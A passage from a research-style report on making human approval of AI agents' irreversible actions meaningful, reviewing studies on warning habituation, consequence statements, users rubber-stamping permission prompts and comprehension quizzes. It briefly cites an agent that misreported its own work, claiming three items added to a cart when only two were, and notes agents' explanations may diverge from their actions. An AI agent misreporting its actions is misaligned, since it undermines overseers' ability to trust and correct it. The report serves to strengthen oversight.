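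Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests go against the user's wishes. At the rates in the study, people using the conventional prompt would approve 5.5 of the 10 and refuse about 82 of the 990 wanted requests. With the ledger, they would approve 2.4 and refuse about 140. The ledger would therefore prevent about three more unwanted actions and block about 58 more wanted ones. Leaving aside reading time, the ledger is worthwhile only if an unwanted action does more than about 19 times as much harm as blocking a wanted one.

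The fuller screen is clearly worthwhile for the owner's contracts, where the ratio is 400 to 1 ($4,000 against $10), but not for an action with $100 at stake. This is another reason to reserve detailed requests for actions with large possible losses. The rates would probably change too, since people who rarely see an unsafe request may become less suspicious of all requests.

### Taking the text from the action itself

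A consequence statement can do harm if it describes something other than what the agent is about to do. The simplest way to produce a statement is to ask the agent to explain its next step, but the explanation may reflect what the agent intended rather than what the action will do, or a mistaken belief about what is in a folder.

People tend to trust these descriptions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw a small example of this while watching people use Magentic-UI. One participant's agent reported adding three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

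The harness should therefore build the statement from the tool call it is about to execute and from what it can observe about the system. In the owner's case, the number 310 should come from a search of the drive. A fixed template could supply much of the wording. If a language model writes the sentence instead, the harness can at least check that the numbers and names match its own records.

The ledger has a recorder that stores each tool call with its inputs and effects, without using the agent's account of them. A second component tracks which files the agent made from which other files. If a new file draws on several sources, the component treats it as descended from all of them, even if some contributed nothing. This will sometimes cause unnecessary concern, but it makes the system less likely to lose track of sensitive data.

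In the study with volunteers, the researchers assumed that the consequence statements were correct, and they tested separately whether the system could find the consequences on its own. It flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke the user's restrictions, missed seven, and classified six as "unknown" because its records were incomplete. Among violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 of 80. This fell to 51 when part of the record was missing, and to 16 when the system kept no running account of earlier steps. A real harness may not record everything its tools do, so some consequence statements will be incomplete however well the designer words them. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer the unknown cases, with an explicit description of what is missing.

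The action must also stay the same after the user approves it. European payment law addresses this problem with a rule called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and requires the authentication code to be specific to both. A code for paying a plumber €50 will not authorize a payment of €500 or a payment to anyone else. The regulation's preamble, available on EUR-Lex, gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason.

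An approval could work like such a code, applying only to the files on the list when the owner saw the request. If a colleague saved another file to the folder a minute later, the agent would have to leave it alone or ask again. For a batch of payments, the law requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, according to the European Banking Authority's page *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*. By analogy, an approval to delete 1,240 files should be tied to the exact files as well as their number.

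Dynamic linking guarantees only that the approved action is the one that runs. A payer can see the right amount and payee and still misunderstand what the payment is for. The owner could approve an exact list of 1,240 files without realizing that 310 of them are the only copies, so she also needs the consequence statement.

### Clearer text and false confidence

Making an agent's work easier to follow can also make people more confident in its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with 12 employees of a large technology company, who had five minutes to judge whether an agent's answer to a question was correct. Half the time they used a standard record of the agent's steps. The rest of the time they used a redesigned version that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence.

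Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the redesign, compared with 271 with the standard record. Overall accuracy barely changed (77.1% with the redesign and 72.9% with the standard record). But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the redesign, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. These estimates are rough because the study had few participants, and the task was to check finished answers rather than to approve actions. The increase in confidence is still worrying, since a user who feels sure has less reason to look at the details.

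One possible cause is the green check mark that the redesign showed next to each requirement the agent believed it had met, even when it was wrong. Reassuring labels such as "safe" or "verified" could have the same effect in a consequence statement. In an earlier round of the same research, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of requirements and assumptions. This is some reason to focus the statement on outcomes and link to an explanation of how the agent reached them.

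Confidence can also be uninformative even without a redesign. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected the agent's output without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect.

Hossain and colleagues' participants had confidence that matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. These results might be more encouraging because the ledger, unlike the redesigned record, gave no verdict and made only correct statements. In real use some statements will be wrong, and the researchers call for a study of whether people notice summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

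## Keeping the request from being approved unread

A consequence statement can't help a user who clicks "allow" without reading it. One reason people do this is that they habituate to recurring messages, which seems to be largely automatic. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, showed security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Attention dropped sharply by the second time a participant saw a warning. It recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the next day's repetitions. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth.

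The participants saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone would see at work. But they had a reason to look, because they had to rate how serious each warning was, and their attention still declined. So telling users to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

### Studies of permission screens and pop-ups

Researchers had measured the problem on phones several years earlier. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 25 people watched, 42% didn't know permissions existed.

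The survey also asked each person what three of the permissions allowed an app to do, and 3% answered all three questions correctly. Some questions tested fine distinctions, such as whether an app that can read calendar entries can also edit them, so more people probably roughly understood the permissions. In the laboratory, 24% had a competent but imperfect understanding. Still, getting everyone to read the screen would have solved only part of the problem.

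In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues looked for ways to make people read the part of a dialog that matters. They ran three online experiments with paid workers. In one, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to require Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. They then saw a convincing imitation of a Windows dialog for approving the installation, which listed the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Among those shown a plain dialog, 61% installed the software when the publisher was fake, compared with 63% when it was real.

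In a smaller experiment with 573 people, a game requested access either to a website cookie, which is harmless, or to every file on the computer. With a plain dialog, 57% granted access to the cookie and 51% to all their files.

The remaining experiment tested habituation directly. The researchers asked 872 people to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. At first, a line of text in the pop-up showed only how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of those shown a plain dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

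This didn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition, since everyone had seen the pop-up many times. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who had seen it only a few times. More repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reprints some of the counts, where 47% responded after one earlier pop-up and 21% after 20. Repetition matters a lot, but more than half of participants missed the change after seeing the pop-up once. Some were probably rushing, and most had years of experience with other dialogs.

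### Habituation to look-alike messages

That experience can carry over to a message a person has never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant saw one security warning, either before any notifications (after the first picture) or after 14 of them.

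One warning, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like the notifications. About 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, and about 46% did when it came after 14 notifications. For a somewhat less similar warning about a browser extension, the share who clicked through rose from about 25% to 39%, though this could be chance. The share did not rise for two warnings that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

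To check whether people were just getting tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Participants reacted to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as after none, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The similarity of the warnings is an uncertain explanation, because the warnings differed in subject as well as appearance. People may have been warier of saving a program than of sharing their location, however often they had clicked "continue".

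The result is worrying for agents because their approval requests usually share one design. A user who has allowed forty file edits and test runs may give little attention to a request to delete 310 contracts, even if it is the agent's first deletion. Limiting the number of comprehension checks doesn't prevent this, because ordinary approval requests also wear down the user's attention. It would probably help to give requests for irreversible actions a layout that the harness uses for nothing else.

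### What each device secures

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared several devices for drawing attention to the important text. The table gives the share of participants who did each thing.

| Device | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from it and couldn't identify it afterwards | Granted access to all files | Granted access to a cookie | Responded to the changed text at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
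| Plain dialog | 61% | 51% | 51% | 57% | 14% |
| Highlighting | 39% | 32% | 38% | 62% | 15% |
| Five-second delay | 31% | 15% | 27% | 36% | 59% |
| Swiping over the text | 36% | 26% | – | – | 58% |
| Typing the text | 32% | 8% | 7% | 23% | 73% |

The figures on granting access are rough, since most come from groups of around 30 people.

The **highlighting** design showed the important text in yellow on black. It did surprisingly well with people seeing it for the first time, and it didn't discourage them from approving harmless requests. But after many repetitions it was no better than a plain dialog. Highlighting makes text easier to find but doesn't require the user to look at it, so it is a weak defense when a message recurs. It may still be useful for a request that a user sees once a month.

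**A delay** keeps the "allow" button inactive for a few seconds. In these experiments, a yellow highlight also moved from the button to the important text during the wait, so the results don't show the effect of a delay by itself. After many repetitions, the combination worked much better than highlighting alone.

A longer delay is not necessarily better, however. When the researchers extended the delay to ten seconds, the share granting access to all files fell from 27% to 19%, but the share granting access to a cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%. The extra wait seems to have made people less willing to approve any request. A delay also doesn't ensure that people read the request. The owner of the shared drive could answer an email instead of reading about the contracts, then come back when the button works.

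**Swiping** required participants to move the mouse across the text before they could approve. In the 2014 study, swiping and typing, the two methods that made people act on the text, remained effective when pop-ups were repeated. With swiping, 58% responded to the change after one earlier pop-up and 55% after 20.

When Busse and colleagues repeated the experiment, the share fell from 55% to 37%, still well above the 15% for the plain dialog. Participants new to the device took a median of 32 seconds to deal with a pop-up, while those on their twentieth took under five. A gesture that never changes can probably become a habit, much like a click.

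Making people type the important text was the most effective method of getting them to read it. The results are also the best available evidence on Aza Raskin's worry that typing a name distracts people from the decision itself. Typing roughly halved installations from the fake publisher, so it can make people reconsider. But 31 of the 96 people who had to type still installed the software, and 23 of those 31 could pick out "Miicr0s0ft" from a list afterwards, compared with only 9 of the 53 who installed it after seeing the plain dialog.

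These 23 people had read, typed and remembered the name, but still went ahead. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Typing had made them pay attention to one field, but they drew the wrong conclusion from what they read, or accepted the risk.

The same could happen with the contracts. Typing the folder's name would show that the owner had read the name, and typing "310 contracts" would show that she had read the number. Neither would show whether she knows that the drive has no recycle bin. Having to type can also deter people from actions they want: only 23% granted access to the cookie when they had to type, compared with 57% with the plain dialog. That is a serious drawback for an everyday request but might be acceptable for a rare deletion.

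**Changing the appearance** of a warning each time is meant to keep it from becoming familiar. In the brain-scanner study, half the warnings always looked the same. The rest rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. Participants' attention declined more slowly with the changing warnings, and the advantage lasted all five days. The difference in the eye-tracking data was modest. The number of points people looked at fell by about 0.115 per viewing for unchanging warnings and 0.091 for changing ones, so the decline was about a fifth slower. Attention didn't recover any better overnight with the changing warnings.

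The participants only looked at pictures of warnings and rated them, so the study measured attention, not decisions. Vance and colleagues call for research on whether varying the warnings changes what people do. A harness could still vary its approval requests with little effort, since four variations were enough. It should probably leave the buttons where they are, because moving them could cause new mistakes.

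**Cognitive forcing** is a broader approach in which the interface makes people think about a decision before they can accept a computer's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the version, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation from the start. Participants tended to dislike the versions that helped most.

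An agent could ask the owner which folders she still needs before showing her what it proposes to delete. If she names the contracts folder, which the agent plans to delete, the conflict is obvious. Unlike the other methods, this gets her judgment before the agent's proposal can influence it. But her judgment may still be mistaken. For example, she might leave out the contracts because she wrongly assumes a colleague has copies, and the agent would treat her answer as support for deleting them.

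### Whether the stakes make people careful

Participants in most of these experiments had little to lose, an obvious weakness. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a version with money at stake. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents by opening messages signed by the University of Bonn, but lost all of it if they opened one signed by "Unknown". The analysis covered 1,236 people, including a comparison group that was offered no bonus.

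The bonus reduced the share of wrong clicks by 12 to 14 percentage points. People who had built up more money before their first loss were also slightly more careful afterwards. This suggests that experiments without stakes somewhat exaggerate carelessness. It's less clear how far this applies to the owner. She has far more at stake than 50 cents, but she may not know that she has anything to lose and might not find out for months, whereas the participants knew the rule in advance and saw their bonus disappear as soon as they made a mistake.

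Refusing also carried no risk in the experiment. In practice, a user who refuses an agent's request may have to do the work herself or explain what she wants instead, which gives her a reason to approve.

### How people approve agents' actions

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer rate of 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users read the requests. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a user who reads every one and always decides correctly will also approve 97%.

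Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, which users reject 39% of the time. The rejections show that users are willing to say no to the agent. But plans may deserve rejection more often, since there are many ways to do a task and a user can dislike a harmless plan.

A better test is to plant a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

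About 17% of testers who saw a planted command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw one after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and the bonus experiment suggests that having something at stake matters. Anthropic also published the result to support making automatic review the default. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many harmful commands in real use are harder to recognize. Even if people caught three times as many when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more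 than half.

The volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe actions even with the conventional prompt. But half of the actions the volunteers saw were unsafe, and their only task was deciding whether to allow them. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else, as an agent's user usually is.

Being a careful person doesn't seem to help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers gave the most scrutiny to requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. For requests to use the internet or outside services, 36% did.

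In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of what has changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't establish this, because people who inspect diffs may be more careful about commands anyway. If the explanation is right, a list of the files that an agent is about to delete might also give their owner something concrete to check.

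Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. This limits how much delay or typing a designer can require, since users who find it too annoying can turn the requests off.

### Habituation or earned trust

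When people approve more and more of an agent's work, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may have learned that the work is good. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart using pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone reviews before they are accepted. They analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell by half, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

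Better agents could also explain the rise in approval. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. But approval depended much more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which is hard to explain if better agents were the main cause. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so reviewing didn't obviously become easier. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people stayed flat or fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

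This is fairly good evidence that improved agents aren't the whole explanation, but trust can also grow with experience. A reviewer may learn which kinds of change an agent handles well, or may get better work from it by learning to give better instructions. Either would produce a rise that follows the reviewer's experience rather than the date.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better than trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how much someone read, because people comment mostly when they find something to object to. A reviewer who reads every line of good code will also approve it and write little.

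Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, also analyzed the text of the comments in these reviews, expecting the language to become vaguer as reviewers lost interest. They measured the variety of words, the amount of information per word, the references to specific code, and whether a comment requested action. None of the four declined over 10,104 comments.

They then converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce, but the comments didn't shift in the same direction across reviewers. A reviewer who had moved to a different part of the project could show the same change, so it isn't a clear sign of habituation.

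The steady language is some evidence that reviewers weren't approving changes without really reading them, but it covers only the comments people wrote. Someone who approves ten changes unread and then writes a thoughtful comment on the eleventh would leave the same record. The two analyses show that experienced reviewers approve more, but not why. Planting a known fault in some of the changes, as Anthropic did with commands, would test more directly whether reviewers read them.

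There is also some evidence that experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but interrupted the agent more often too. This could be sensible for most coding, since users can stop the agent when it goes wrong and undo the damage. It doesn't work for an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting files, because the files may be gone by the time the user interrupts.

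Even well-earned trust is a poor reason to approve an irreversible action without reading the request. An agent earns trust mostly through routine work, and a hundred good file edits are little evidence that it will notice when a contract has no other copy. If $4,000 worth of contracts is at stake, even a 1% chance that the agent missed this justifies half a minute of reading.

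## Asking questions that have a right answer

A user can read every word of an approval request and still misunderstand it. The obvious check is to ask "Do you understand?" or "Any questions?", and most people who obtain consent for medical research seem to do this. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (O'Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 115 of them, mostly in hospitals. Of the 101 who said they check that participants have understood, 93 encourage questions, 89 ask participants whether they have understood, and only 35 ask them to explain the study back.

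Even these checks may be rarer than staff report. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, which found that staff did not confirm the participant's understanding in nearly 83% of them. The recordings come from a different study, and its researchers may not have counted "Any questions?" as a check, so it's unclear how much the surveyed staff exaggerated.

### Why a "yes" is weak evidence

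In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) compared what people thought they understood with what they did understand. They gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, followed by eight multiple-choice questions. On average, participants answered 6.81 questions correctly and rated their understanding at 4.22 out of 5. People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the ratings and scores put people in the same order).

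Tănase and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy between perceived and actual understanding. The study shows that a person's rating is a poor guide to their score, but it doesn't show that people were overconfident in general, because the average rating and the average score were about equally high. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers recruited online who weren't awaiting a procedure, so real patients may judge their own understanding better or worse.

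A self-rating also doesn't show which fact a person has missed. The share of correct answers ranged from 95% on the easiest question to 65% on the hardest, and the consequences of refusing were among the harder topics. The owner of the 310 contracts could get seven out of eight questions right, have good reason to feel confident, and still lose the files because the fact they missed was that the shared drive has no recycle bin.

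Participants' scores were not detectably related to whether they would sign the consent form. If the same is true of approval requests, clicking "allow" is even weaker evidence of understanding than saying "yes".

Other evidence does point to overconfidence. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes a study of 105 patients in Argentine rheumatology trials. About half (51.4%) rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. People also often fail to notice a specific misunderstanding. Among 140 patients and caregivers interviewed after leaving emergency departments, those who had misunderstood some part of their care or instructions noticed a difficulty only 20% of the time.

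"Any questions?" also relies on people knowing what they don't know. The owner who believes there is a recycle bin has nothing to ask. Some people also don't feel able to ask questions, including 40% of research participants in interviews cited by O'Sullivan and colleagues. *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a Japanese trial of breast cancer screening in which 92.0% of participants said the coordinator had confirmed their understanding, but only 2.7% asked for further explanation. The explanations may have been excellent, but participants who were confused without knowing it would also have asked nothing. People may feel freer to question an agent than a doctor, but that wouldn't help the owner, who doesn't know there is anything to ask.

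### How much people usually understand

The value of a check depends partly on how many people misunderstand without it. Medicine has the most data on this, though some of the best-known figures are easy to misread. Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, reviewed studies of consent to surgery and to clinical research. Patients showed adequate overall understanding in 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it (29%), and understood the risks adequately in 5 of 14 (36%). In clinical research, participants adequately understood the aim in 14 of 26 studies (54%) and their right to withdraw in 7 of 16 (44%).

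These are percentages of studies, not patients. Suppose a reviewer considers understanding adequate when at least 80% of a study's patients grasp the point. A study in which 75% grasped it would count as a failure, even though most of its patients understood.

Later papers often blur this distinction. Nishimura and colleagues give the 54% as the share of patients and research participants who understood a study's aim. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) cites the review as showing that around 50% of participants understood all components of consent, and so do Pietrzykowski and Smilowska. The review did not measure how many participants understood all components.

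Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of clinical trial participants and estimated that 75.8% understood they could withdraw at any time. The earlier review's figure of 44% was a share of studies rather than of people. Tam and colleagues also estimated that 69.6% understood the trial's purpose, 67.0% its risks, and 52.1% randomization. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, perhaps because producing an answer is harder than recognizing one. Understanding had not improved over 30 years.

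People joining a trial have far more to take in than the owner of the shared drive, but they also have staff to explain it, so these figures are only a rough guide to approval requests. They do suggest that a designer shouldn't assume nearly everyone who reads a request understands it.

### What quizzes with feedback have achieved

A quiz can improve understanding as well as measure it, if people learn the right answer after a mistake. Nishimura and colleagues found only three interventions of this kind tested in randomized trials, and only one had a statistically significant effect. That trial, published by Taub and Baker in 1983, had 100 elderly volunteers. Those in the quiz group who made a mistake took the quiz again, up to three times. The quiz group scored 89%, compared with 69% for the control group.

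In the other two interventions, staff asked people with schizophrenia questions while explaining a study to them, and gave the right answer either immediately or after the person had tried to answer. Scores were 68% and 67%, compared with 57% without the questions. These comparisons included only 24 and 32 people, so they could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points.

Trials published between 2008 and 2018 on consent to surgery and other medical procedures look much more encouraging. Eleven of 13 interactive digital programs improved patients' comprehension, as did all three interventions in which staff used teach-back or tested patients and corrected their mistakes.

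There are several reasons why the two sets of results differ:

- **The newer programs did more than ask questions.** Only five of the 13 included a test with feedback. All five improved comprehension, but so did six of the eight without one, so animations or the freedom to explore may explain much of the benefit. Among the three interventions led by staff, only one was a quiz, after which a nurse phoned patients to go over the results. The other two used teach-back.
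- **The participants and subjects were different.** The newer trials mostly involved patients about to have a particular operation. The older ones involved research studies, with elderly volunteers or people with a serious mental illness.
- **The reviewers had different rules for including studies.** Nishimura and colleagues left out older quiz experiments that were not properly randomized. In many, only people who failed the first test took another, so there was no fair comparison group. An earlier review by Flory and Emanuel had been less strict, and O’Sullivan and colleagues cite it as reporting five trials in which testing with feedback helped.

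The counts are also too small to be strong evidence. If each intervention had an even chance of showing an improvement, three successes out of three would happen one time in eight, and exactly one success out of three would happen three times in eight. The same success rate could therefore have produced both results. None of the newer trials had a low risk of bias, and nearly half had a high risk.

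The trial in *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) gives a better idea of what people learn from a quiz. Patients read about a study of nerve damage from chemotherapy, either on a paper consent form or on a tablet. The tablet showed a video and the same form, followed by seven questions with four options each. After a wrong answer, it returned the patient to the relevant part of the form. Patients had up to three tries at each question, and the quiz took about four minutes.

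The next day, 55 patients answered 12 questions online. Those who had used the tablet got 75% right, compared with 58% for those who had read the paper form. On the five questions repeated from the quiz, the scores were 85% and 63%. On the seven new questions, they were 68% and 54%, so the tablet group had learned more than the answers to the quiz.

But one of the "new" questions, about treatment for an accidental burn, was very similar to a quiz question about injuries. The tablet group got it right 96% of the time, compared with 59% for the paper group. Without that question, the gap on new questions shrinks from 13.5 percentage points to about 9.5. The tablet group did no better when asked whether participants could leave the study at any time (85% compared with 86%). People seem to learn mostly about the topics a quiz covers, which is a good reason to ask only about material facts. The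 video may also explain some of the improvement, and 20 of the 75 patients never took the second test.

When Rowbotham and colleagues asked participants how well they had understood the consent form, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. A researcher who relied on those answers would have missed the 17-point difference in the patients' scores.

*Test-enhanced learning in medical education* summarizes laboratory research in which answering questions helped people remember material better than studying it again, and feedback added to the benefit. Memory matters less for approval requests, because the user decides within a minute or so. Feedback on these requests is useful mainly because it can correct a mistake before the agent acts.

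### Writing the questions

An approval request has room for one or two questions, so each has to be good at detecting a mistake that could change the decision. The advice below is based mostly on reasoning, because researchers have tested whole quizzes far more than ways of writing questions for agents to ask.

Each question should test one material fact. If the owner answers "no" to "Will everyone lose these files permanently?", she may think that her colleagues will keep their access or that someone can restore the files. The agent can't tell which belief to correct.

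The question should also be about a consequence rather than a detail in the text. "How many contracts will the agent delete?" has a right answer, but the owner can copy "310" from the request without thinking about what it means. Asking what a colleague could do next month makes the owner apply the facts to a situation. The consequence statement can stay on the screen while she answers, because the aim is to test her understanding, not her memory.

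Questions that people can answer with "yes" are risky because some people agree with almost anything. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* reports that 15 participants in research on diabetes in pregnancy all agreed with the first three statements about their trial, which were true. Then 13 agreed that all the treatments in the trial were standard for their condition, which was false, and the other two were unsure. The 13 may have believed it, but they would have given the same answers if they had agreed with every statement without reading it. Even people who don't tend to agree can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

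In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options should come from misunderstandings that users are likely to have. A developer could find these by asking test users open questions about a request and collecting their mistakes. If the wrong options are obviously wrong, a person who has misunderstood the request can still find the right answer by elimination. They will probably choose a wrong option if it matches what they believe, and their answer will then show what they misunderstood.

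Here are two questions for the owner:

> Next month, a colleague needs the signed office lease. How can they get it back from the drive?
>
> - From the recycle bin
> - From an earlier version of the folder
> - By asking the agent to undo the deletion
> - They can't get it back from the drive

> After the deletion, who can still open the Hartley supply agreement on the drive?
>
> - Your colleagues, because the deletion affects only your computer
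> - Anyone who has opened it before
> - Your colleagues, until they approve the deletion too
> - Nobody

The first question tests whether she knows that the deletion is permanent. Two of its wrong options are assumptions users may carry over from other systems, and the third overstates what the agent can do. The second question tests whether she knows that her colleagues lose the files too. Both questions say "the drive" because the harness can check the drive but can't check whether someone has a paper copy. The right answer, like the consequence statement, should come from the harness's own records. If it came from the agent, a user who knows better than the agent could be marked wrong.

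The harness should shuffle the options each time, because the right answer comes last in both questions and users would soon learn where to click.

Even when the options are shuffled, both right answers are the worst outcomes on the list. A user who sees many such questions could learn to pick the worst one, so some questions should have a reassuring right answer. For example, if an agent is about to delete a customer's account but keep the invoices, it could ask what will happen to last year's invoices.

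An "I'm not sure" option would give people an alternative to guessing. It probably won't catch most misunderstandings, since someone who is sure that deleted files go to the recycle bin has no reason to choose it.

### How much a right answer tells the agent

The value of an answer depends on how much more often people who understand give it than people who don't. Suppose that p is the share of users who understand, a is the chance that someone who understands passes the check, and b is the chance that someone who doesn't understand passes it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person who passes understands is:

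p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Suppose that 70% of users understand a request, which is close to what Tam and colleagues found for the purpose of a trial. Asked "Do you understand?", 99% of those who understand say yes, but so do 90% of those who don't. On a question with four options, 95% of those who understand choose the right answer, while the others guess and are right 25% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. For 1,000 users, they give the following results:

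| Check | Understand and pass | Misunderstand and pass | Chance that someone who passes understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| "Do you understand?" | 693 | 270 | 72% |
| One question | 665 | 75 | 90% |
| Two independent questions | 632 | 19 | 97% |

A "yes" hardly changes the estimate because nearly everyone says it. Even if only 80% of those who misunderstood said yes, as the emergency department figures might suggest, the probability that someone who said yes had understood would rise only to 74%. One question with a right answer is much more informative. Adding a second catches most of the remaining misunderstandings, but about 68 of the 700 people who understood, or roughly 10%, would fail the two-question check.

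The quality of the wrong options matters about as much as the number of questions. If two of the three wrong options are so implausible that people who misunderstood guess between the other two options, half of them pass, and one right answer raises the probability that the user understood to only 82%. If the wrong options are tempting enough that only 10% of those who misunderstood pass, one right answer raises it to 96%. That is almost as good as two questions on which people guess at random, and only half as many of the people who understood fail.

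The 97% figure also assumes that passing the first question by luck doesn't make it easier to pass the second. Questions about the same request are rarely independent, because the wording of one can give away the answer to the other. If people who guessed the first answer correctly have a 50% chance of passing the second question, the figure falls to 94%.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence much more, so the first answer is a much better test of understanding than the third. Someone who guesses up to three times at a four-option question, without repeating an answer, will get it right 75% of the time. If everyone who understands also passes within three tries, a pass raises the probability that someone understands from 70% to only about 76%. The real figure could be higher if people learn from the feedback, as they seem to have done in the trial by Rowbotham and colleagues, but a pass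 alone doesn't show that they learned.

A wrong answer can be misleading too, especially when misunderstandings are rare. If 70% of 1,000 users understand, 260 fail a single question, and only 35 of those had understood. If 95% understand, about 85 fail, and 48 of those had understood. More than half of these failures are false alarms, which is a reason to treat a wrong answer as a prompt to explain rather than proof of a misunderstanding.

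These figures also show when a second question is worth asking. In the earlier decision rule, d was the chance that a check catches a misunderstanding and f was the chance that it blocks a sound action. If any wrong answer blocks the action, one question gives a d of 0.75 and an f of 0.05, and a second raises them to about 0.94 and 0.10. With the rule's other invented figures (a 5% chance of misunderstanding, $0.50 of the user's time for each question, and $10 lost for each sound action blocked), the second question costs about $0.95. When $4,000 worth of contracts is at stake, it prevents an expected loss of $37.50, so the owner should get both questions. When $100 is at stake, it prevents an expected loss of about $0.94, slightly less than its cost even before counting the attention it takes away from other requests.

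## Having the person explain the action back

A multiple-choice question catches only the misunderstandings its writer thought of. The owner of the shared drive might know that nobody can restore the contracts but wrongly believe that her accountant has copies of them all. None of the options in the earlier questions would reveal this. With teach-back, she explains the action in her own words, which may reveal a mistake nobody predicted.

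### The procedure

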